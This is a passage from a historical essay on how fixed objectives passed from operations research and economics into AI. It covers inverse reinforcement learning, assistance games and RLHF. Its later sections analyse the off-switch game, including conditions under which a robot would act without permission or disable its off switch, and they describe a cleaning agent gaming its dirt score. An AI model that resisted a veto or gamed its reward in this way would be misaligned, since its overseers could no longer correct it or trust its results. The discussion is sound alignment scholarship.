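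The modellers' reply, *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* (Chaiken, Ignall and colleagues, 1980), objected that the Wallaces were using a comment on an article that barely mentioned New York as a pretext for repeating old allegations. Green and Kolesar's main defence is that the mayor's office had asked for cuts, and that the models identified the changes likely to do the least harm. They add that political considerations also affected the choice. The department was saving at least $5 million a year by 1974, and the analysis helped the city defeat lawsuits by neighbourhoods and the firefighters' union.

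That last success bears out Churchman's worry. The analysts had stated their assumptions, and Walker had explained that the objective depended on local values. But in court and in public, a computer model of response times made the closures look like a technical decision.

### Paying people by the measure

The trouble in New York came from how planners used the measure, since firefighters did not earn more for arriving sooner. Tying people's pay to a measure causes a different problem, because it gives them a reason to change what they do. This was common in the Soviet economy, where ministries set output targets for factories and managers received large bonuses for meeting them.

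In a 1958 article on "success indicators" in Soviet industry, the economist Alec Nove described how managers adapted their products to the units in the plan. When planners measured a product such as sheet glass by weight, factories made it too thick, and when they measured it by area, factories made it too thin. For example, a factory can meet a target of 100 tonnes with about 10,000 square metres of glass four millimetres thick, or with half that area at eight millimetres. If the target is 10,000 square metres, making the glass two millimetres thick instead of four saves half the material.

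The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained in 1959 that factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible because their targets were set in tonnes. A well-known cartoon in the magazine *Krokodil* showed a nail factory fulfilling its plan with one gigantic nail. The cartoon was satire, and complaints in the press cannot establish how much output the targets spoiled, but they show that the authorities knew about the problem.

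Measuring a target in a different unit distorted production in a different way, and adding targets gave managers more goals to trade off against each other. Targets also gave managers a reason to hide how much they could produce. Joseph Berliner, an American economist who interviewed former Soviet managers, found that they avoided beating a target by too much because planners would raise it the next year. A manager who could produce 120 units against a target of 100 might stop at 102.

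Steven Kerr, a management scholar at Ohio State University, found the same kind of mistake in American organisations. His article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975) describes universities that hope for good teaching but promote people for research. It also describes an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay claims accurately and measured accuracy by counting complaints and returned cheques. Customers complained when they received too little but usually kept quiet when they received too much, so the staff learned to pay whenever they were in doubt.

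Kerr blamed, among other things, managers' fascination with "objective" criteria and their habit of rewarding whatever was easiest to see. He also acknowledged that some managers were getting what they wanted and only claimed to hope for something else. Most of his cases are illustrations, so they show that the mistake occurs in many kinds of organisation, but not how often.

### Goodhart's remark

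The best-known statement about measures and targets comes from monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 paper for a conference in Australia that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

The regularity he meant was the relation between the amount of money in the economy, national income and interest rates. British data from the 1960s suggested this relation was stable, so the Bank expected it could control the growth of money by changing interest rates. In 1971 the authorities removed the ceilings on bank lending and relied more on interest rates. Over the next two years the broad money supply grew by about 25% a year, much faster than the equations had predicted.

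Part of the explanation is that the old data came from a period when banks could not compete freely. Once the ceilings ended, banks bid for large deposits. At times a company could borrow from one bank at, say, 10 per cent and deposit the money with another at 11. If it did this with £1 million, the measured money supply rose by £1 million, although the company had spent nothing.

Goodhart's remark is therefore about a prediction that fails when policy changes the conditions it depends on. In his example, nobody was rewarded for raising the money supply. The more familiar version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about the auditing of British universities. Her version fits the Soviet glass example better than Goodhart's does, but it leaves out his qualifier "tend to". Some measures stay useful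 as targets, particularly when the easiest way to improve the number is to do the job well.

### Two tasks and one bonus

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out when an employer should avoid strong incentives. One of their examples was the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

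A small version of the model shows the reasoning. The baker hires an assistant, who puts effort *x* into baking loaves and effort *y* into helping customers. She can count loaves but cannot measure help. She pays a fixed wage *w* plus a bonus of *b* for each unit of *x*. The assistant chooses *x* and *y* to maximise

*w* + *bx* + *m*(*x* + *y*) − ½(*x*² + *y*²) − *kxy*

Here *m* is his willingness to work without a bonus, and the squared terms mean that each task becomes more tiring the more he does of it. The constant *k*, between 0 and 1, measures how much effort on one task makes the other more tiring. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

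*b* + *m* = *x* + *ky* and *m* = *y* + *kx*

and solving these equations gives

*x* = *m*/(1 + *k*) + *b*/(1 − *k*²)

*y* = *m*/(1 + *k*) − *kb*/(1 − *k*²)

A larger bonus raises *x* and lowers *y*. The assistant is less helpful than before because baking has tired him, not because he has become lazier.

Suppose *m* = 6, *k* = ½, a unit of baking is worth 3 to the baker, and a unit of help is worth 6. Paying him the full 3 for each unit of baking may seem natural.

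| Bonus | Baking | Help | Value to the baker before wages | Assistant's enjoyment minus fatigue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 36 | 18 | 54 |

With the bonus, the assistant works harder, but the baker gains nothing because the extra loaves only make up for the lost help. The assistant is also worse off by 6 before pay, so she has to pay him at least 6 more in total to keep him as satisfied as before, which makes the fixed wage better.

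To find the best bonus in general, let *p* be the value of a unit of baking and *q* the value of a unit of help. Wages only move money between the two people, so the best bonus is the one that maximises their joint gain. For each extra unit of baking that a slightly higher bonus produces, the baker gains *p* and the assistant bears an extra cost of *b*. He also gives *k* fewer units of help, which costs the baker *kq*. The small reduction in help saves him nothing, because he had already chosen the amount at which a little more or less made no difference to him. The joint gain stops rising when *p* − *b* − *kq* = 0, so the best bonus is

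*b* = *p* − *kq*

In the example, the best bonus is 3 − ½ × 6 = 0. If help were worth only 2, the best bonus would be 2. If help were worth 8, the formula would give −1, so a baker who could not charge her assistant for baking should pay a fixed wage.

Chance makes the best bonus smaller still. If the number of loaves also depends on luck, with variance σ², a bonus makes the assistant's income uncertain. Suppose he needs an extra ½*r*σ²*b*² to accept that risk, where *r* measures how much he dislikes it. The best bonus is then

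*b* = (*p* − *kq*) / (1 + *r*σ²(1 − *k*²))

Earlier economists had used risk to explain weak incentives. Holmström and Milgrom showed that weak incentives can be best even without risk. In their extreme case, *k* is 1, so the worker minds only how much he does in total. Any bonus for the measured task then makes him abandon the unmeasured one. If the employer cannot do without the unmeasured task, she should pay a fixed wage, even if she can measure the other task perfectly.

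This conclusion depends on three assumptions. First, the two tasks must compete for effort. If *k* were negative, so that practice at one task made the other easier, the best bonus would be larger than *p*. Second, the employer must have no other way to encourage help, such as asking customers about it or promoting helpful staff. Third, the assistant must be willing to give some help without being paid for it. If *m* is zero, he does nothing for a fixed wage, so a bonus cannot reduce his help. The best bonus is then the full 3, and customers get no help. A machine that responds only to its reward is more like this last case than like a helpful assistant. AI researchers later compared reward functions with incomplete employment contracts.

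An employer may also be able to change the jobs instead of the pay. Holmström and Milgrom showed that it can be better to give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. The baker could pay one assistant per loaf and another a fixed wage to look after customers. She could then reward baking strongly without drawing anyone away from customers, although she would still have to check the quality of the loaves.

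## 1985 to 2015: how AI adopted the maximising agent

Around 1975, when Stuart Russell wrote his first AI programs, researchers assumed that they could give a computer complete knowledge of a problem and "a perfectly stated goal", as he told the podcast Practical AI in 2020. The goal was usually a condition to meet, such as checkmate or a delivered parcel. Since then, Russell writes, a consensus has formed around the rational agent, which perceives and acts to achieve its objectives as fully as possible. The ideas behind this agent reached AI by several routes, each bringing different parts of the fixed-objective assumption.

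### Diagnosis without preferences

Some of the first medical programs used probabilities. A full description of ten diseases, which can occur in any combination, and ten symptoms takes more than a million probabilities. Designers could reduce this to 109 by assuming that each patient had only one disease and that, given the disease, the symptoms were independent. *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991) reports that one such program correctly diagnosed over 90 per cent of cases of acute abdominal pain, compared with 65 to 80 per cent for expert physicians.

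AI researchers lost interest in this approach in the early 1970s anyway, because its assumptions were unrealistic and "if-then" rules seemed closer to how experts think. MYCIN, a program for diagnosing bacterial infections, used such rules and attached a degree of certainty to each. In effect, it treated all infections as equally common. Henrion and colleagues illustrate the danger of this with mononucleosis, which is fairly common, and Hodgkin's disease, which is rare but can look similar in a biopsy. If mononucleosis is 100 times as common and the biopsy fits both equally well, the odds are 100 to 1 in its favour, but a program that ignores frequency would rate the two as equally likely.

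Russell recalls that large expert systems kept giving wrong answers because they handled uncertainty badly. From the mid-1980s AI researchers returned to probability, mainly through the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. Pearl's 1988 book, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, popularised *belief networks*, diagrams whose arrows show which quantities directly influence which others. A program using one needs probabilities only for those direct influences.

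Decision analysts already had a richer diagram, the *influence diagram*, which Ronald Howard and James Matheson described in 1981. It adds rectangles for decisions and usually a single diamond for the decision maker's utility. In Henrion and colleagues' example, the decision is whether a patient with chest pain should have heart surgery, and the utility combines length of life, quality of life and cost.

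Suppose the program puts the chance of serious heart disease at 40 per cent, and two patients have given it these utilities.

| Outcome | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Disease, surgery | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Disease, no surgery | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No disease, surgery | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| No disease, no surgery | 1 | 1 |

For the first patient, surgery is worth 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.86 and no surgery is worth 0.8. For the second patient, who minds the operation more, surgery is worth 0.7 and no surgery is worth 0.8. Only the first patient should have surgery, although both have the same diagnosis.

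Horvitz, Breese and Henrion's 1988 survey, *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence*, presented both kinds of diagram to AI researchers. But much later research used only belief networks, which contain no decisions or utilities. AI therefore adopted the decision analysts' approach to uncertainty sooner than their approach to preferences. Haddawy's *Introduction to This Special Issue* (1999) describes a surge of interest in Bayesian decision theory over the previous five years.

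This route gave AI an objective in the form of a single number, supplied from outside the machine and known to it, but not the assumption that the number was complete. Henrion and colleagues write that every model simplifies a person's preferences, and they recommend testing whether changing the model would change the advice. They also tell AI readers that identifying the objectives is usually the most important stage in modelling preferences, and that it is important not to omit a key one. RACHEL, a program they describe, advised on infertility and built a new diagram for each case from the preferences of the people involved.

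### The tiger behind the door

Robots face a problem like the doctor's, because their sensors may not show exactly where they are. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is an MDP in which the decision maker has only imperfect evidence about the current state. In 1973 Richard Smallwood and Edward Sondik published in *Operations Research* an exact method for solving POMDPs over a limited number of steps. The method tracks the probability of each state and updates it after every observation.

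Anthony Cassandra, Leslie Kaelbling and Michael Littman, then at Brown University, brought this work into AI planning with *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (1994). They credited OR both there and in a longer 1998 article, so in this case there is strong evidence that the ideas came from OR.

The 1998 article includes a small example that became standard. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the tiger's door scores −100 and opening the other scores 10. Listening costs 1 point and indicates the correct door 85 per cent of the time. If the agent has heard the tiger twice on the left and never on the right, the probability that it is there is

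0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.97

The expected score from opening the other door depends on how far the reports for one side outnumber those for the other.

| Lead for one side | Probability that the tiger is there | Expected score from opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 |

If the agent opens one door and then stops, and does not discount later points, the best policy is to listen until it has heard the tiger behind one door three more times than behind the other. If meeting the tiger scored −20 instead of −100, a lead of two would be enough. The agent calculates how far to trust what it hears, but it takes the score of −100 as given.

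The POMDP therefore brought all five parts of the fixed-objective assumption into robot planning, although it relaxed the assumption that the machine knows the state of the world. The mathematics also allows a modeller to treat the objective as something the agent cannot observe directly, but in these early planning problems the designers supplied the rewards.

### A book in the company library

Reinforcement learning has roots in psychology and control theory. Barto describes it as one of the earliest ideas about how to build AI. Alan Turing sketched a machine that would learn from pleasure and pain in 1948, and in 1954 Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley simulated reinforcement learning in a neural network on a digital computer. Meanwhile, control theorists used dynamic programming to calculate the best policy, mostly without learning. In a history reproduced in the blog post *History of Reinforcement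 learning (IRL part-2)* (2020), Sutton and Barto describe these as two threads that researchers pursued independently, with a less distinct third thread connecting them.

Chris Watkins brought together the two main threads almost by accident. He recalls in *Turing Award 2025* that he attended a machine learning workshop in California in 1987, when he worked for Philips in England. Bored by one talk, he interrupted to ask whether the speaker had worked on animal learning. The speaker replied that it had "all been done". Richard Sutton liked the question and gave Watkins some papers, including a 1983 paper in which Sutton, Barto and Charles Anderson described a program that learned to balance a pole.

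Watkins read the 1983 paper repeatedly on the flight home. He thought the algorithm was highly original but could see no theory that explained why it worked. He looked for one in the Philips library and found *Applied Dynamic Programming* (1962), by Richard Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus, which taught him about MDPs. Bellman and Dreyfus assumed that the planner knew every probability and reward in advance, but Watkins asked what would happen if a small animal lived inside an MDP without knowing how it worked.

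His answer, in a thesis of 1989, was *Q-learning*. The program stores an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action *a* in state *s* and makes the best choices afterwards. After each step it adjusts that estimate:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward it has just received, *s*′ is the state it has reached, and the maximum is over the actions available there. The step size α controls how far the estimate moves.

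Suppose a program that plans the baker's deliveries estimates the bridge route at −50. The first leg takes 20 minutes, and the program's best estimate from that point on is −25. With γ = 1, the new total is −45. If α is 0.1, the program moves its original estimate a tenth of the way towards that total, to −49.5. It never has to work out how often there is a queue on the bridge. In 1992, Watkins and Peter Dayan published a full proof that the estimates converge on the right values, under conditions that include repeatedly trying every action in every state.

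In December 1989, a few months after Watkins submitted his thesis, Barto, Sutton and Watkins presented reinforcement learning in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks* as a way of solving the sequential decision problems of dynamic programming. OR's influence is unusually clear here, because Watkins names the book he used and Bellman had developed the book's central method at RAND. However, the pole-balancing program already worked before Watkins used the book, so dynamic programming explained and improved reinforcement learning but did not start it.

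In both psychology and dynamic programming, the objective came from outside the learner, but in different senses. An experimenter decides when to give a rat food, but food is a reward only if the rat is hungry. In an MDP, the reward number defines what the agent is trying to get. Reinforcement learning weakened one part of the fixed-objective assumption. Howard's toymaker had a complete table of rewards, whereas Watkins's learner discovers its rewards as it acts. It still treats each number it receives as correct. If the baker's program receives −20 for a leg that frightened a cyclist, it treats −20 as the full value of that leg, even though the number may leave out the cyclist.

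The requirement to maximise was also less strict in practice than in theory. Barto writes that it usually matters more for a reinforcement learning system to keep improving than to reach optimal behaviour.

The stability of the objective also has a source in economics. Russell explains that researchers typically assume *stationary preferences*, an idea he credits to Tjalling Koopmans, so that they can write the value of a sequence as a discounted sum of rewards. Preferences are stationary if a person ranks any two sequences that begin with the same outcome as she would rank their remainders if those started now. Many people would prefer one cake today to two tomorrow, but two cakes in 31 days to one in 30. These preferences are not stationary, because both of the later options begin with the same 30 days without cake. No discounted sum fits them, because the first choice requires *u*(1) >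 γ*u*(2) and the second requires the reverse, where *u*(*n*) is the reward from *n* cakes and γ is the daily discount factor.

### Counting mistakes

Most machine learning systems learn from examples, without trial and error. Recht, as quoted by Programmable Mutter, compares the task to filling in a spreadsheet column that someone forgot to complete. The analyst tries many formulas on the rows where the answer is known and keeps the one that predicts it best. In symbols, the program chooses a formula *f* to minimise

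(1/*n*) Σ *L*(*y*ᵢ, *f*(*x*ᵢ))

where *x*ᵢ is the information in row *i*, *y*ᵢ is the correct answer, and *L* is the loss from predicting *f*(*x*ᵢ) instead. Researchers call this average the *empirical risk*. It estimates an expected loss, which is what Abraham Wald meant by risk.

The link with Wald is one of method as well as vocabulary. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer, treated the recognition of printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory, with a cost for each kind of mistake. According to Reboot, Recht's account of pattern recognition begins with Bill Highleyman, who worked on the same problem in the early 1960s. Wald's work was not the only source, however. Astronomers were minimising squared errors more than a century before he was born, and Frank Rosenblatt's early neural network drew on other parts of statistics.

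Wald's loss function was a table of consequences that somebody had to fill in. Machine learning researchers often use a standard formula instead. Suppose a program inspects 100 batches of fuzes, of which five are bad. One version accepts every batch and makes five mistakes. Another catches all five bad batches but rejects ten good ones. If every mistake counts the same, the first version is better. But if accepting a bad batch is a loss of 20 and rejecting a good one is a loss of 1, the first version loses 100 and the second loses 10. Researchers can give mistakes different weights, but like the inspector in the earlier example, they cannot learn from the data what the weights should be.

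Training loss therefore introduced an objective expressed as a single number, with a formula that is set from outside and stays fixed during a training run. The training algorithm uses this formula, but the finished program need not act to minimise the loss. A program that has learned to recognise bad fuzes just classifies the next batch, without trying to change the fuzes to make them easier to classify. It has an objective in a weaker sense than a planner or a reinforcement learner does.

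Researchers came to treat the objective as complete out of habit. Kyunghyun Cho, a machine learning researcher who has spent most of his career minimising average losses, writes in *The Irrational Decision by Recht* (2026) that people often create an incorrect proxy and declare it "the perfect objective". He adds that people tend to assume a decision that is best on average is also best for a particular person, when it may not be.

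### The textbook agent

By the mid-1990s AI had several methods for maximising some quantity and several older ones for reaching a goal. Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook organised them all around the rational agent, which does whatever it expects will maximise its *performance measure*, given what it has perceived and what it knows. Outside observers set this measure. In this framework, search, logic, probability and learning are different ways of building such an agent.

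Goals are a special case of this scheme. *Decisions under Uncertainty*, a set of teaching slides, gives a utility of 1 to worlds that meet the goal and 0 to all others. Herbert Simon had used the same two values for satisfactory and unsatisfactory outcomes. But when outcomes are uncertain, an agent that maximises expected utility will always choose the plan most likely to succeed. If a van would get a parcel to Leeds with probability 0.98 and a helicopter with probability 0.981, the agent will send the helicopter, because cost is not part of the goal, whereas Simon's decision maker could accept the van.

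The textbook also made it seem natural to build the performance measure into the agent. In the third edition, Russell and Norvig describe an agent's utility function as essentially an internal version of that measure. A designer who copies the measure into the agent and expects it to behave well has accepted all five parts of the fixed-objective assumption. Russell told Practical AI that the first three editions "kind of solidified that model". That seems fair, since the methods were already in use and the book gave students a common way to understand them.

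### What students learned about choosing the measure

Russell and Norvig did include a version of the criterion problem. In a footnote to the 1995 edition, they warn that people who set performance measures often get what they ask for. Their example is a cleaning agent that scores a point for each gram of dirt it removes. If a room collects 50 grams a day, ordinary cleaning scores 50, but an agent that also carries in a kilogram of dirt and cleans it up scores 1,050. They point out that the designer wants a clean floor, which is harder to measure than the weight of the dirt. They moved the example into the main text in later editions.

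Russell and Norvig's chapter on utility also drew on decision analysis. The second edition explains how to elicit a utility with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, covers multiattribute utility with the siting of an airport as an example, and describes the work of a decision analyst. Russell's own textbook therefore said more about identifying objectives than his later criticism of AI and neighbouring fields would suggest.

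Other teaching materials started with the calculation. *One-Off Decisions*, a section of an AI textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, lists the assumption that utilities express an agent's preferences. *Making Simple Decisions*, a set of slides for a course based on Russell and Norvig's book, gives the example of a buyer choosing whether to get tickets for two performances together for $30 or separately, nearer the time, for $20 each. The buyer has a 0.4 chance of being free for each performance, and the "value" of going is 20.

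Buying tickets separately costs 0.8 × 20 = $16 on average, because the buyer pays only when free to go. That is $14 less than the pair of tickets, for the same expected number of performances. The student never has to ask where the value of 20 came from. It does not affect the answer here, because separate tickets are better for anyone willing to pay $20 for a seat. But exercises like this give no practice in finding a value when the answer does depend on it.

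Some AI researchers saw that the goal itself needed examining. In *Background to Qualitative Decision Theory*, Doyle and Thomason (1999) imagine a man called Aethelred who tells a financial planner that he wants to retire at 60, partly because he is worried about his health. A program that took "retire at 60" as its objective would search for the best way to do it. A good adviser might explore such plans too, but would also be willing to challenge the goal.

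Elicitation therefore reached AI mainly in work on systems that advise someone, where there is a client to question. A student who went on to train classifiers or game-playing programs would usually have found the objective already set, as a loss formula or the game's score. Including the warnings in a textbook also did not ensure that readers used them. The dirt-collecting agent shows how a measure can fail, but the fix is obvious. Hitch's convoys and New York's fire companies were harder cases, because several people had plausible measures and each measure ranked a different plan first.

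### Recht's history

In *The Irrational Decision*, Recht treats much of this as one story that began in the 1940s, when mathematicians set out to design computers that would act as ideal rational agents. According to Hedgecock's *Messy people vs authoritarian systems*, Recht bases his account on four fields: optimisation, game theory, randomised experiments and statistical prediction. Recht calls their shared outlook *mathematical rationality*. In this view, a decision is a calculation about risk, with defined actions and outcomes and a number for judging the result.

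Recht thinks this works very well for some problems. Computer chip designers, for example, simplified their task by using standard components, then used optimisation programs to place them. Dan Davies points out in *everything is a nail, or at least it ought to be* that this created feedback, because optimisation needs fast computers and also helps engineers design faster ones. Chips suit optimisation because their designers control everything inside them. In the BCG Henderson Institute interview *The Irrational Decision with Ben Recht*, Recht contrasts this with George Stigler's diet of flour and navy beans, where it was too hard to write down everything that people want from food.

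He also explains why comparisons between people and machines tend to favour machines. A fair comparison needs a defined task, good data and an agreed score, but once those exist, engineers can build a machine to raise the score. Tasks without them, such as deciding between a playground and a fire station, rarely appear in such comparisons. Davies similarly writes that in optimisation "all the work is done in deciding what to measure" and what to optimise. Charles Hitch had told operations researchers much the same in the 1950s.

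Reviewers have found gaps in the argument. Hedgecock, who recommends the book, writes that Recht alludes to the ownership of data and computer systems but does not explore it in depth. Ownership matters because the owner of a system usually decides what it will maximise. Another objection is that computers play little part in many of the book's examples of failure, such as rigid rules for testing medicines, and people could have made the same mistakes with pencil and paper. That weakens the claim that computers caused the problem, but it fits the history of OR, where analysts were choosing bad criteria before they had computers.

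Recht's account explains AI's fixed objective best for optimisation and statistical prediction, whose methods passed into AI. It is weaker as a history of continuous influence, because Newell and Simon turned away from optimisation in the 1950s and many later AI researchers knew little about it. Much of the mathematics of the 1940s and 1950s reached AI only three or four decades later, when researchers such as Watkins and Kaelbling borrowed it from other fields.

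### Whether anyone chose it

One reply to Russell's criticism is that AI researchers never decided to adopt a standard model. Nobody argued that designers should write down everything they want with complete certainty. Researchers wrote algorithms, and an algorithm needs some definition of success. Search programs need a goal test, logic programs need a statement to prove, and reinforcement learners need a reward. On this view, AI would have had fixed objectives even if OR had never existed.

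The reply explains well why the objective comes from outside, since a program has to get its task from somewhere. It explains the other four parts of the assumption less well. Newell and Simon's programs showed that a specification does not have to be a single number. It does not have to stay the same either, since Simon's house seller lowered his price when no good offers came. Bernard Roy's method for comparing airport sites could leave two options unranked. Researchers in human-robot interaction also wrote algorithms, but they had to deal with the difficulty of writing objectives down.

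Convenience probably accounts for much of the rest. A fixed number lets researchers prove that an algorithm converges and compare one program with another, and neither is easy if the objective may change partway through. But convenience does not explain why the number was so often a discounted sum of rewards or an average loss. Those forms were available because economists, statisticians and operations researchers had already worked out the mathematics. Watkins already had a working algorithm when he went to the library. He could have looked for a theory that left open what the animal wanted, but the book he found started from a known reward.

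## 2000 to 2026: objectives learned from human choices

The book Chris Watkins found in the Philips library assumed a known reward. Control engineers had already tried to work backwards from behaviour to the objective that would explain it. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, took a policy as given and looked for the criteria that would make it the best one. Their ten-page RAND memorandum solved only simple cases. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, gave a complete analysis of the problem for linear systems with a single control and quadratic costs.

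The ship from the earlier example shows why the problem is hard. Its helmsman corrects half of any deviation each minute, which is the best policy if the cost per minute is *x*² + 2*u*² and every minute counts equally. It is also the best policy if the weight on fuel is 4/3 instead of 2 and each minute counts for only 0.8 as much as the one before. In general, halving the deviation is optimal whenever the fuel weight *k* and the discount factor γ satisfy

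*k* = 2γ / (2 − γ)

An observer who only sees the helmsman correct half the deviation each minute cannot tell which of these cost functions he is using, but the two would lead to different corrections if conditions changed. If the helm had half its usual effect, a helmsman with the first cost function would correct about 30 per cent of the deviation each minute, and one with the second about 27 per cent.

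### Many rewards for one behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought this kind of problem into AI with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the rewards behind observed behaviour. Ng and Russell suggested using it to learn skills from experts or to find out what a natural system is optimising.

They found that far too many rewards fit any given behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains the extreme case of a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every behaviour optimal. Ruling out zero does not help much. Suppose an observer knows the probabilities facing Ronald Howard's toymaker and sees him advertise whenever a toy succeeds and do research whenever one fails. Howard's equations show that this is optimal if the difference between what a success and a failure earn is at least three times what he spends. He spends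 2 units and the difference is 9, but he would behave the same way if it were 900.

Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a linear program, so they could find an objective with the kind of mathematics that George Dantzig had used to pursue one. The margin needs a limit, because multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the margin by ten. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) add a maximum reward and a penalty that favours rewards that are zero in most states. For the toymaker, such a rule would make the gap between success and failure as wide as the limit allowed, regardless of the figures in his accounts.

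Cao, Cohen and Szpruch confirm that even perfect information about an agent's optimal behaviour does not identify its reward. But they prove that when the agent's choices include some randomness, an observer can recover the reward, apart from a constant, by watching the agent under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

A program can sometimes perform as well as an expert without identifying the expert's reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng considered tasks such as driving, where it is hard to write down how to trade one aim against another. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features. Suppose an expert driver averages 50 minutes and two sudden stops per trip, and the reward subtracts *a* for each minute and *b* for each stop. A program with the same averages gets the same average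 score as the expert, −50*a* − 2*b*, whatever *a* and *b* are. But someone still has to list the features. If the list omits distance to cyclists, the program can match both averages while passing much closer to cyclists than the expert does.

There is less evidence of borrowing here than for Q-learning. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, treat the engineers' problem and the AI researchers' problem as the same. But according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, machine learning researchers and economists developed several inverse methods independently, and the connections between the methods were found only later.

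An observer may also take people's mistakes for preferences. Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumes the player is perfectly rational may conclude that he wanted to lose. To avoid this, the machine needs a theory of how people fall short of their aims. If either the theory or the estimated reward is wrong, behaviour alone may not show which.

### A machine that accepts a veto

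If a program estimates a reward and then maximises it, the objective is fixed again by the time it acts. Russell proposes that the machine should remain uncertain about the reward and keep learning about it while it works. In an *assistance game*, the machine's job is to maximise a reward that the person knows and the machine does not. The machine starts with probabilities for different possible rewards and revises them as the person acts, gives instructions or raises objections.

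Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a very small version. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow or veto it. Suppose the action is worth +4 to the human with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0

on average. If the robot waits, and the human knows the true value and vetoes the action when it is bad, the average is

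0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8

The robot therefore does better by 1.8 if it leaves the off switch working. The same reasoning shows that free information cannot make a rational decision maker worse off on average. A robot that was certain the action was worth +4 would expect 4 either way and have no reason to keep the switch.

The result depends on the human choosing well. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth

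2.8(1 − *e*) − 1.8*e* = 2.8 − 4.6*e*

which falls below 1.0 when *e* exceeds about 39 per cent. That sounds like a generous allowance, but it shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If the robot thinks the action is good with probability 0.95, it will act without permission once it expects the human to be wrong more than about 7 per cent of the time.

A machine is sometimes right to ignore a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car carrying an unaccompanied toddler should not offer the child an off switch. The danger is that a machine may wrongly treat an adult the same way. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends their model to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, because the original assumptions about both are typically unrealistic. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human's rationality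 is limited, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not.

Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that exaggerated doubt makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that the human's veto is the only source of information in their model. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed from them, and then decide. The model also assumes that answering questions takes none of the human's time or attention. If each question took more than 1.8 points' worth, the robot in the example should stop asking.

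Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a programming error can remove the robot's incentive to accept a veto. If the programmer left out the possibility that the action was worth −6, the robot would treat every veto as a mistake. Carey would prefer a machine whose obedience depended on one small, verified component rather than on a correct description of everything people might want. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that a machine might not value learning, or might not learn people's actual preferences.

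A robot may also know things that the human does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) describes a person who wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, while her assistant knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code scores 0.

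| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running code, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where running it scores −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it scores +2. The overall average is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. So even when the human is perfectly rational, the best assistant sometimes acts without asking her. Garber and colleagues also find that giving the human more information, or the machine less, can make the machine defer less often. Uncertainty about the objective gives a machine good reason to accept correction, but it does not guarantee that the machine will.

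### Scores from comparisons

Developers of chatbots mostly adopted a simpler way of learning objectives. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human judgements of which of two short clips looked better, so nobody had to write a formula for a backflip. OpenAI later applied the method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, to language models. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

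The usual formula dates from 1952 and carries the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, explains its use in training. If answers A and B have scores *r*_A and *r*_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If 60 per cent of raters prefer A, the average loss is

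−0.6 ln *P* − 0.4 ln(1 − *P*)

which is smallest when *P* = 0.6. Solving the formula for the difference in scores gives

*r*_A − *r*_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

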